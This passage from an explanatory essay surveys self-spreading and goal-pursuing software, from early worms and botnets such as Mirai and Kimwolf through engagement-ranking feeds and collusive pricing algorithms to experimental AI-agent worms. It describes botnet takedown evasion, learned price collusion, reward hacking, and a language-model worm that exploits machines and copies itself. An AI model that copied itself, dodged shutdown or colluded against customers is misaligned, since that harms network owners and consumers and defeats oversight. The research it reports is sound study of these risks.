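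*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments with the first worms at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where they did useful work on idle machines at night. One evening the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning it had crashed 100. They speculated that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines. The worm kept loading this faulty copy onto new machines, which crashed, so it kept looking for more. The researchers shut down every copy with a special packet, a feature they had included in case something like this happened.

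If they were right, a copying error had drastically changed the worm's behaviour. The error did not lead to evolution, however, because the damaged copies crashed before they could reproduce.

#### Evolution in artificial worlds

The biologist Thomas Ray avoided this problem by inventing Tierra, a simulated computer on which random changes often leave a program working. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes how he started it with a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing but copy itself. Tierra occasionally altered an instruction at random. When its memory filled up, it usually deleted the oldest programs first, but it deleted a program sooner if it made errors. Programs that copied themselves quickly and with few errors therefore became more common.

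Ray soon found programs that he hadn't written. Some were parasites, only 45 instructions long, that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Then programs appeared that the parasites couldn't use, and others that made the parasites copy them instead. One program could copy itself with just 22 instructions.

Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself, but *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a simulation that started without one. The researchers filled it with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. At each step, the simulation joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. Very little happened at first, but in about 40% of runs, a string that copied itself over its partners appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over much of the population. This happened even when the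 researchers added no random changes, because the strings created enough variation by rewriting each other.

These experiments are good evidence that self-copying code can arise and become more elaborate without anyone intending it, but they are much weaker evidence about the internet. The strings in *Computational Life* ran automatically whenever they met, whereas a computer on the internet normally treats an unexpected packet as data and discards it. The choice of programming language also matters. *Computational Life* reports no self-copiers in a language with only one instruction, and Ray designed his language for self-copying programs.

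It is also not obvious that Tierra's parasites acquired an aim. A single parasite fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because its code is fixed and it would keep running the same instructions even if they stopped producing copies. Only the whole population adapts, over many generations. Such adaptation would still be worrying in worms, because a population that adapts to every repair is difficult to get rid of, whether or not any single copy has an aim.

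#### Evolution in the wild

There is some evidence that real malware (software written to do harm) can change by accident. In the 1990s the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described how Microsoft Word had damaged viruses in its documents while copying them. Some of the damaged versions still spread, because Word's programming language could often keep running after an error. In this respect the language was closer to Ray's simulated machine than ordinary software is.

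WannaCry may be the best case. In *WannaCry Aftershock* (2019), the security company Sophos counted more than 12,000 variants and looked closely at about 2,700 that made up nearly all the infections it was still detecting. All of these could get past the off switch that Hutchins had found, but their encryption component was damaged, so they spread but couldn't lock anyone's files.

That looks a lot like selection. Versions with a working off switch stopped spreading, and versions that locked people's files were discovered, leaving a worm that few owners noticed. But people probably defeated the switch by editing the program, and the damage to the worm's encryption gave it no new ability. Selection also made this worm less harmful, because versions that stayed hidden spread better than versions that locked files. It won't always do that, since it favours whatever spreads.

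Many malware authors build in variation by making each copy scramble its own code so that antivirus programs won't recognise it. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), by Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami and Péter Ször, points out that such copies only look different and keep the same functions, but argues that malware could in theory evolve new ones. Nobody appears to have documented a worm in the wild that gained a new way of spreading, or a new target, through random changes and selection. Such a worm could have gone unnoticed, but security companies take apart so many samples that they would probably have found a successful one.

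### Whose purposes the worms served

Worms can adapt how they spread only within limits set by their authors. Morris's worm had four ways into a machine. Nimda, another 2001 worm, had at least five, including the back doors that Code Red II had left open. If one method failed, the worm tried the next, but none of these worms added a method to its list. The flaw that held Code Red back was fixed only because somebody released a corrected version. A worm that used a language model to choose its next step could adapt beyond such limits.

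Worm authors also chose the intended outcomes, as far as we can tell what those were. They regularly misjudged how much their programs would copy themselves and whom this would hurt. As a result, much of the harm was unintended. Such accidents are frightening because a small mistake can spread around the world before its author notices. Slammer made most of its infections before any administrator could have responded.

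Of these worms, Morris's came closest to resisting people's objections, through its one-in-seven rule. He foresaw that administrators would send the worm a false signal to keep it away, so he programmed it to ignore that signal one time in seven. He made that choice before anyone had objected. After he released the worm he wanted it to stop, but he had no way to send it a command. WannaCry did stop when Hutchins's website responded, but it would also have stopped if someone had registered the domain name by chance.

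Worms also routinely keep spreading after they have served their purpose. Analysts were still recording infection attempts by Morris's worm in early December 1988, a month after its release. Staniford and colleagues saw Code Red return every month, as programmed, though they couldn't explain why it grew stronger each time. Both worms kept running the same instructions on unpatched machines, as abandoned malware such as Conficker still does. Neither program searched for new ways to achieve anything beyond its task, and a machine's owner could remove either worm by restarting the machine and installing the patch.

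## Botnets: hijacked machines under command

A botnet's operator can tell its software to stop, which Robert Morris could not do with his worm after he released it. The software gets onto each machine much as a worm does, or arrives in an email, and then waits for orders. Investigators can go after whoever sends the orders, which should make a botnet easier to stop than a worm. Even so, some botnets have survived several attempts to shut them down, and others kept running for years after their operators had left.

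### How a botnet takes orders

In the simplest design, every hijacked machine, or bot, regularly contacts a command server for the operator's orders. The bot usually finds the server by looking up a domain name, so the operator can switch servers by changing the name's record.

Anyone who seizes the domain name or the server cuts off all the bots at once. Operators therefore give their bots several names to try, or make them calculate new ones. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, used the date to calculate 250 names a day. Its creators needed to register only one of them, while defenders had to block all 250. When a coalition of companies and researchers began blocking them, the creators released a version that calculated 50,000 a day.

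A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, because the bots pass information to each other. Computerworld describes such designs as more common than centralized ones, although Mirai and Kimwolf, which consisted mostly of household devices, both used command servers. Storm, which spread by email from January 2007, put its bots on a file-sharing network. Each day the bots calculated 32 search terms from the date and looked them up to find where to get their orders. In 2008, Thorsten Holz and colleagues showed that researchers could exploit this design by calculating the same terms and filling the search results with junk.

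Taking over a botnet's address often isn't enough to control the bots. Many accept only commands with a valid digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, researchers can count the bots that contact them but can't make the bots delete themselves.

Seizing the servers also leaves every machine infected, and few people check devices such as televisions for malware. If the operator finds a way to reach the bots again, they can regain control of the botnet.

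### Mirai

Mirai infected cameras, home routers and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Each bot tried random addresses and, when a device answered, tried ten logins from a list of 62. If one worked, the bot reported this to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. Mirai then shut down rival malware on the device, including other versions of Mirai. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but the password still worked, so another bot could infect it again.

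Mirai started from a single address on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices for much of the autumn and briefly reached 600,000 in late November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The devices were weak, and Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that most sent less than 250 bytes a second while looking for victims, about one six-thousandth of the rate of a machine infected with Slammer. But together they could send a website so much traffic that other users couldn't reach it, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack.

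On 21 October 2016, a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn, a company that answered name lookups for many popular websites. People were unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Press reports described an attempt to take down the internet. Bursztein, who worked on the 2017 study, disagrees in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. He thinks the famous websites were collateral damage in a fight between gamers, because the same attackers' other targets were all connected with gaming. He was probably right. In 2020, someone who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part, and US prosecutors said the attack had been aimed at Sony's PlayStation network.

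Mirai's original makers may have had nothing to do with the attack on Dyn. They had published the code three weeks earlier, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers with no infrastructure in common. The attack on Dyn came from a different group than the September attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website.

Much of this was done for money, and some operators rented out their botnets to anyone who wanted a website knocked offline. The most frequent target was Lonestar, a Liberian phone company, which was attacked 616 times. Bursztein reports that the man responsible, Daniel Kaye, admitted that a competitor had paid him $10,000 to attack the company. Kaye's version of Mirai also disabled about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers during an attempt to infect them. He told a German court that he had never meant them to stop working, which is believable because he couldn't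 have used disabled routers in attacks.

The original makers' motive is less certain. Bursztein thinks they probably built Mirai for fights between gamers. Their motive could still have been commercial, because running a popular Minecraft server can be profitable and players leave if it keeps going offline. One of the makers also co-owned a company that sold protection against this kind of attack.

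### Kimwolf

Anthropic based its estimates for an AI worm on the Kimwolf botnet. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security research team XLab, attributes Kimwolf to the group behind an older botnet called Aisuru.

A home router normally blocks uninvited connections from outside, which should have protected most of Kimwolf's victims. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* explains how Kimwolf got past this using residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through other people's homes so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Many cheap TV boxes arrive with proxy software already installed. Kimwolf's operators sent requests through these services to connect to the box itself instead of a website. Many boxes had a maintenance feature that accepted commands without a password. Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in the network of IPIDEA, a large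 proxy provider, were open in this way.

Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary because it's much easier to count internet addresses than devices.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| XLab | Addresses that contacted a captured command domain on 4 December 2025 | 1.83 million |
| XLab | All addresses that contacted it during the takeover | 3.66 million |
| Synthient | Addresses in a typical week | About 12 million |
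| Synthient | Devices (an estimate) | More than 2 million |

Home connections often change their IP address, so one TV box can be counted several times. XLab also missed bots that were using other command servers, and it considers 1.8 million devices a cautious estimate. The US authorities are more cautious still, putting the figure at over a million in a statement published by Alaska Native News. The evidence for two million is reasonable, but the figure is a security company's estimate, not a direct count.

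The operators sold access to the hijacked connections, at $1,400 a month for unlimited use, and apparently took payment for installing another company's software on the boxes. When Synthient connected to that software's network, it saw a stream of attempts to break into email accounts and websites with stolen passwords. The operators also sold attacks, some of which reached nearly 30 terabits a second, almost 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs's website in 2016.

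It's hard to say how many attacks there were. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025, a burst it suspected was mostly showing off. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* alleges only "more than 25,000" in total. The two figures can't measure the same thing. When Antonakakis and colleagues merged repeated commands in their Mirai data, 64,000 commands became about 15,000 attacks.

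#### Attempts to shut it down

Kimwolf lost its command domains to takedowns at least three times in late 2025. The operators replaced them, and on 12 December they began storing the server's address in a record on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Thousands of separately owned computers keep copies of this record, so no company can delete it. If investigators seize a server, the operators only have to edit the record to point to another. The operators also left a message claiming to have hundreds of servers and taunting those trying to stop them.

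Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a newer version in February 2026. It could read the record through five public services and, if that failed, contact a server hidden by Tor, a network that conceals a machine's location. Unit 42 says the developers added this in direct response to the December takedowns.

Closing the route by which Kimwolf spread may have done more good than seizing its domains. IPIDEA blocked access to the boxes on 28 December, after a warning from Synthient. On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized command infrastructure belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, while Canadian and German police acted against their suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department said the four botnets had by then infected more than three million devices. In May, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old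 Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. He faces unproven charges in Canada and the United States. Nobody seems to have published a count of Kimwolf's bots since the seizure, so it's unclear how much of the botnet is left.

### Did Storm defend itself?

In 2007, several researchers who investigated the Storm botnet soon found their own networks under attack. Joshua Corman, who worked in IBM's security business, said the botnet knew when someone was investigating it and punished them. If that was literally true, Storm detected a threat to itself and acted against it.

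The retaliation may have followed an automatic rule, such as "flood any address that probes our machines too often", or the operators may have read their logs and chosen whom to attack. Corman described it as instantaneous, which suggests a rule, since people can't watch logs around the clock. But the operators certainly chose some targets themselves. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks had found earlier that year that Storm was attacking anti-spam websites and a rival gang. Researchers weren't sure at the time which explanation was right. The fastest responses were probably automatic, judging by their speed.

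Kimwolf's retaliation was more obviously human. After XLab took over one of the botnet's domains, the developers put an insult aimed at Chinese people into the attack code. KrebsOnSecurity reports that a person calling himself "Dort", whom prosecutors identify as the arrested man, claimed responsibility for at least two "swatting" attacks on Synthient's founder. Swatting is making a false emergency call that sends armed police to the victim's home, which nothing in Kimwolf's software could have decided to do. KrebsOnSecurity isn't a neutral source, because Dort harassed Krebs too, but the criminal complaint also alleges a swatting.

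### Hajime, the botnet that locked the door

Hajime appeared in October 2016 and infected the same sorts of devices as Mirai. The following April, the security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices. Hajime was peer-to-peer. Researchers who analyzed it found code for spreading but none for attacking. It closed several of the network ports that Mirai used to infect devices. It also displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a well-intentioned hacker, "just a white hat, securing some systems".

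Nobody has publicly tied Hajime to an attack. Someone who knew only its behaviour might think that the internet had developed an immune system.

The claim by Hajime's author may be true, but the botnet's behaviour is weak evidence for it. Mirai closed the same kinds of network ports to keep rivals out, so until it attacked, a botnet preparing for a huge attack would look just like one protecting people. Hajime's author could also send the bots new code at any time. The protection was poor, because restarting a device removed Hajime and left the device open to whichever worm reached it first.

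We do know who was improving it. The researchers who discovered Hajime published a list of its bugs, and the author fixed them.

### Botnets that nobody runs

Conficker infected millions of computers, but its operators hardly used it. In April 2009 they made some of the machines install a spam program and fake antivirus software, and later they abandoned the botnet. Defenders kept control of the domain names that Conficker generated, so the bots contacted them instead of the operators. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten analysed records of these contacts in 2015, six years after the defenders took over, and found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. The infections were disappearing even more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

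PlugX is an older spying tool. Around 2020, Mustang Panda, a group that the US government says was working for China, modified it to spread on USB sticks. The group later abandoned the IP address it had used to control this version, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia obtained that address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 other IP addresses contacted it every day, and nearly 2.5 million did so over six months, from more than 170 countries. As with Kimwolf, these are counts of IP addresses, not computers.

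An abandoned bot does very little. It starts up with the computer, tries to spread, checks for commands and tries again later if there are none. It can still do harm, because it slows down networks, wastes people's time and leaves a way in for others. Conficker's bots check commands for a signature, so defenders could count the bots but not control them. The PlugX worm had no such check, so a criminal could have spent $7 and taken over every machine that connected. The missing check also let defenders send the worm a command to delete itself. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used that command, with court approval, on about 4,200 American computers.

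### Hard to stop, but for whose purposes?

These cases show that a system can be extremely hard to stop without having any aim of its own. Kimwolf was hard to stop because people kept repairing it, while Conficker has lasted on computers whose owners didn't fix them.

Botnets can make small adjustments to how they operate. When defenders took down some of Kimwolf's servers on 4 December, many of its bots switched to the next domain in their list. That domain belonged to XLab, so the switch exposed the bots to researchers who were trying to stop them. The bots were following a list and could not evaluate whether the new domain was good for the botnet. The developers made all the more sophisticated changes, such as the move to Ethereum.

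People also set the outcomes, whether money, revenge, spying or possibly, in Hajime's case, the public good. People noticed the objections too. Kimwolf's operators taunted those taking down their domains, while a TV box can't distinguish a court-ordered seizure from a power cut. Conficker and PlugX carry on beyond their task more clearly than any other software in this section, but they are still following their old instructions. Neither has found a new source of orders or any use for the machines it holds.

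Someone might object that this standard is too strict. If Storm automatically attacked anyone who probed it, then it detected threats and acted to reduce them, and perhaps a minimal aim requires nothing more. After all, Dennett allows that even a thermostat has beliefs, if only barely.

We could say that Storm had a very simple aim, on Dennett's account or Franklin and Graesser's. But suppose the attacks had backfired, and every flood had brought in ten more researchers. A system trying to protect itself would have stopped. Storm's rule would have kept flooding people until the operators changed it, so by Kenton and colleagues' test the aim belonged to the rule and its makers together, as with a thermostat. The rule also protected whatever its makers were doing at the time, which was mostly sending spam.

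A rule like this can still be dangerous. If a researcher had probed Storm from a hospital's network, Storm would presumably have flooded the hospital with traffic, although nobody had decided to attack it. The objection would be much stronger if the bots had worked out on their own that they were being investigated and tried different defences until one worked, but no botnet described here did that.

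## Algorithms that pursue a target at users' expense

Many commercial programs are more adaptable than Storm's bots, which would have kept attacking researchers even if every attack had backfired. A program that picks posts for a social media feed or sets prices for a shop measures the results of its choices and chooses differently when something else works better. But it gets better only at what its owner has it measure, which may not be what users want.

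### Proxy targets

Social media companies earn money by keeping people entertained while they see advertisements. But *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that "entertain the user" is too vague to determine which post a person should see next. Companies therefore use a measurable proxy, such as clicks, replies or viewing time. Clicks are a sensible proxy because people often click on things they like, but people also click on things that annoy them.

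Suppose a local feed can show only one of two posts. One explains the new bus timetable, and the other accuses cyclists of ruining the town. Users can rate a post from −1 (show me fewer like this) to +1 (show me more).

| | Bus timetable | Attack on cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Users who click | 4% | 10% |
| Average rating | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The program doesn't know these numbers. It keeps an estimate of each post's click rate, and updates it whenever it shows the post:

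new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, α, controls how much a single result counts. If α is 0.01 and the estimate is 6%, a click raises the estimate to 6.94%, and a showing without a click lowers it to 5.94%. After several hundred showings of each post, the estimates are close to 4% and 10%. The program then shows the attack on cyclists 95% of the time, and the timetable 5% of the time in case people's tastes change.

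When the algorithm showed the posts equally often, 1,000 showings brought 70 clicks and an average rating of +0.1. Now they bring 97 clicks and an average rating of −0.17. More data won't fix this, because the algorithm doesn't use the ratings. Similarly, AI agents can earn a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking.

The company could fix this by changing the target. If it scored each post by its click rate plus w times its rating, the timetable would score highest whenever w was above 0.1. But people rate posts far less often than they click on them, so the company would have far less data on ratings, and it would also lose clicks.

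A shop's profit can also be a proxy for how well it serves its customers, because a shop that overcharges normally loses them to its rivals. But if the programs that set prices learn not to compete, shops can make money without serving customers well.

### Programs that learn to overcharge

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each used a program to choose among 15 prices. The programs had no information about how customers would react and no way to communicate, but each could see what both had charged in the previous period. They started by choosing at random and experimented less and less as they learned.

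The programs used Q-learning, which extends the feed's rule to take account of the future. For each combination of the two previous prices, and each price it could charge next, a program keeps an estimate, Q, of the profit that will follow:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q next period)

δ is the weight the program gives to the future, which was usually 0.95. There are 15 × 15 combinations of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so each program had 3,375 estimates to learn, and it updated only one per period.

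Calvano and his co-authors measured the outcome like this:

profit gain = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πN is the profit under ordinary competition, and πM is the profit if the two firms acted as a single monopoly. A score of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across many settings, each run for 1,000 sessions, the average score ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. In the main example it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

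Calvano and his co-authors then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first made less profit than if it had left the price alone. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish cheating. Programs that had no memory, or ignored the future, priced almost competitively, which fits this explanation because punishment couldn't work for them.

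#### Was it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival also responded with a cut in 960 of the pairs. Punishment is an unlikely explanation for that response, because the program had made itself more expensive. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same outcome, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of what caused that return.

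They also calculated the most a program could earn if its partner's strategy stayed fixed. A single price cut rarely paid, but the best long-term plan would have earned 17.5% more on average. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. On this account, prices stay high because neither program tries the alternatives, not because either is deterred from trying them.

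This is convincing, although most of the pairs trained for a fixed time instead of until their behaviour settled. In five pairs trained in the original way, the possible gain was smaller, at 10.4%. Customers pay the same high price whether or not a threat sustains it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that such prices can emerge and persist without punishment, so an investigator who looks only for punishment could miss them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also discusses programs that reach high prices but have too little memory to make threats.

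#### Real markets

There are good reasons to doubt that exactly this happens in shops. Calvano's programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster, but only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

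The programs' strategies also depended heavily on which program they had trained with. When Calvano and his co-authors paired each trained program with one it had not trained with, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that would still take years at one price change an hour.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might buy software because its market was already changing, which would distort the comparison. They therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

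Assad and her co-authors found in a 2020 working paper that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though nobody has shown that the stations' programs learned to do this as Calvano's did.

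Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had them set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it the prices were. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such models can follow plain-language instructions in many settings, which makes them plausible candidates for setting real prices.

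*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another 2024 experiment, in which language models ran firms that sold several goods. The models divided the markets without communicating, so that each firm specialised. But these experiments usually involve identical or nearly identical models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real competitors use different models, instructions and data, and that any of these differences might disrupt the coordination.

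### Feeds that promote what people react to

In February 2023, Twitter (now X) offered users both a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, a real counterpart to the example with the two posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the top ten posts from both feeds for 806 American users and asked the users about each post. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

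| | Ranked feed compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger in the posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wants to see more like it (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see more like it (political posts) | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, and only its political posts resembled the attack on cyclists. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a company with millions of posts might do better.

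*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a feed might drift away from what its users care about. The researchers compared the stated values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm tended to favour posts that did not (−0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

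The mismatch may arise because people argue with posts they dislike. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". A user who replies to infuriating posts could therefore see more of them and reply to those too. This loop is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether it causes the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from just 149 people.

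#### Effects on users

Showing people angrier posts doesn't necessarily change their views. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching users both to and from a chronological feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

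People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards some conservative opinions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This could also explain the earlier null result, since the Facebook and Instagram users had already been using the algorithm for years.

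Neither switch affected which party people supported, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. In another experiment, published by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues in 2025, a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The two results are compatible because the extension targeted only hostile posts, while switching feeds changes many things at once.

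There is good evidence that engagement ranking promotes angry political posts that users would prefer not to see, but much weaker evidence that it does users lasting harm. A shift in political opinion is an important effect, but people disagree about whether it counts as harm.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can cause harm much faster than feeds can. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash.

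According to the regulators, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis (contracts that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 the company started a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was usually a reasonable proxy for how much the market could absorb.

High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the E-minis and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades increased the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000.

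At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. By then many programs that traded individual shares had shut down because prices were moving so strangely. With few buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% above or below their earlier level, so investors whose shares had sold for half their value could not get those sales reversed.

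The cause is still disputed. CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, replied that the fund had a legitimate reason to sell and accounted for less than 9% of the volume at the time. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. That makes it unlikely that a sudden change in their programs' behaviour caused the crash, but behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day may still make a crash worse.

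In 2015, American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash with a program that placed huge sell orders he never meant to complete. He pleaded guilty the next year to placing such orders, though he had apparently switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall. The regulators' original explanation still seems the best because it accounts for the speed of the fall. In that explanation, several programs reacted to each other, and none of them had to be aiming for a crash.

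### The firm or the algorithm?

Unlike the programs behind an outage or a worm, some of these programs find their own means of reaching a target. Amazon's delayed Enactor kept retrying the same update, and Code Red spread properly only after somebody corrected it. But Calvano's programs learned to keep prices high without being shown how, and a feed's algorithm can learn which posts provoke people without being programmed to recognize anger. By Kenton and colleagues' causal test, such a program has an aim only while it keeps learning. A pricing program with a frozen strategy no longer passes because it can't adjust to a new rival. Calvano's programs were still learning when they were paired with rivals they hadn't trained with, so they won back much of their extra profit. The frozen programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested with unfamiliar rivals couldn't. The fund's selling program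 in 2010 would never have passed the test, because it could change only how fast it sold.

Many people would say that the firm, not the algorithm, acts against users, because the firm chooses the target, sees the results and keeps the money. At X, for example, engineers decided how much a reply should count. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Facebook's own researchers warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. If a company gets such a warning and keeps the same target, the harm is no longer an accident. The firms' intention was even clearer in a case described in *Learning to Charge More*, in which sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on their prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement.

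The usual reply is that nobody planned some of the strategies that algorithms learn. The poster sellers used software to collude, but nobody told Calvano's programs to collude or to answer a price cut with another. The difference matters legally because competition law mostly targets agreements, and firms that reach high prices without communicating have generally broken no law. It also isn't obvious which firm to blame. In the German markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had the software, so neither owner could have produced the increase alone.

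The reply is right about the means but much less so about the outcome. A firm that tells a program to maximise profit has little reason to be surprised when the program finds a way to charge more. If the programs would have reacted the same way to a price rise, the "punishment" is also a weaker example of an independent strategy than it first seemed. Calling the result planned would be misleading, but the firms set the target and could replace it as soon as they noticed its effects.

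A feed can take account of a user's clicks on a "show me less of this" button if the company includes them in the target. Otherwise, an angry reply may be the only objection the program receives. X's code treated a reply as a success, so a user's protest made similar posts more likely to appear. The program isn't resisting the user in such cases, because it has no information that the reply was a protest.

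None of these programs acted to keep itself running beyond its task. The fund's program kept selling for several minutes while prices recovered, then stopped when it had sold its 75,000 contracts. A five-second pause had been enough to interrupt the crash, and no program acted to get around it. Feeds and pricing programs run for as long as their owners want them to, but an owner who profits from the target has little reason to change it.

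## AI-driven attacks whose aim people set

A pricing program can work out its own strategy, but it can only change prices. An AI agent with a command line can try almost anything a person at the keyboard could. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, criminals and spies told such agents to break into other computers and let them choose much of the method.

A traditional worm exploits a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop it by repairing them. An AI agent can examine each machine and plan an attack to suit it. If it could also install itself on the machines it took over, repairing even ten flaws might not stop it. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found no credible threat that they would copy themselves, although the models could complete many of the steps separately. Three groups have since tried to combine the steps.

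### A worm without a list

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm, mostly at the University of Toronto, and described it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It used an open language model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most language models need. Software around the model split the work into small steps, with separate prompts for making a plan, comparing it with what had already failed, carrying out an action, summarising the result and judging whether the agent was making progress. After several steps without progress, the software made the agent try another idea. Copies of the worm shared what they had learned, and those on machines without a GPU sent their prompts to machines with one.

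The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help.

| | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines taken over with an administrator's powers | 23.1 |
| Machines that ended up running a copy of the worm | 20.4 |

Copies therefore reached about 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues also state that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3. The network has 33 machines, so the correct share is 70%.

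Only 44% of the attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty code for a sensible plan. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied rough success rates for finding a flaw (80%), exploiting it (53%) and installing a copy (88%), which gives a complete attack about a 37% chance of success.

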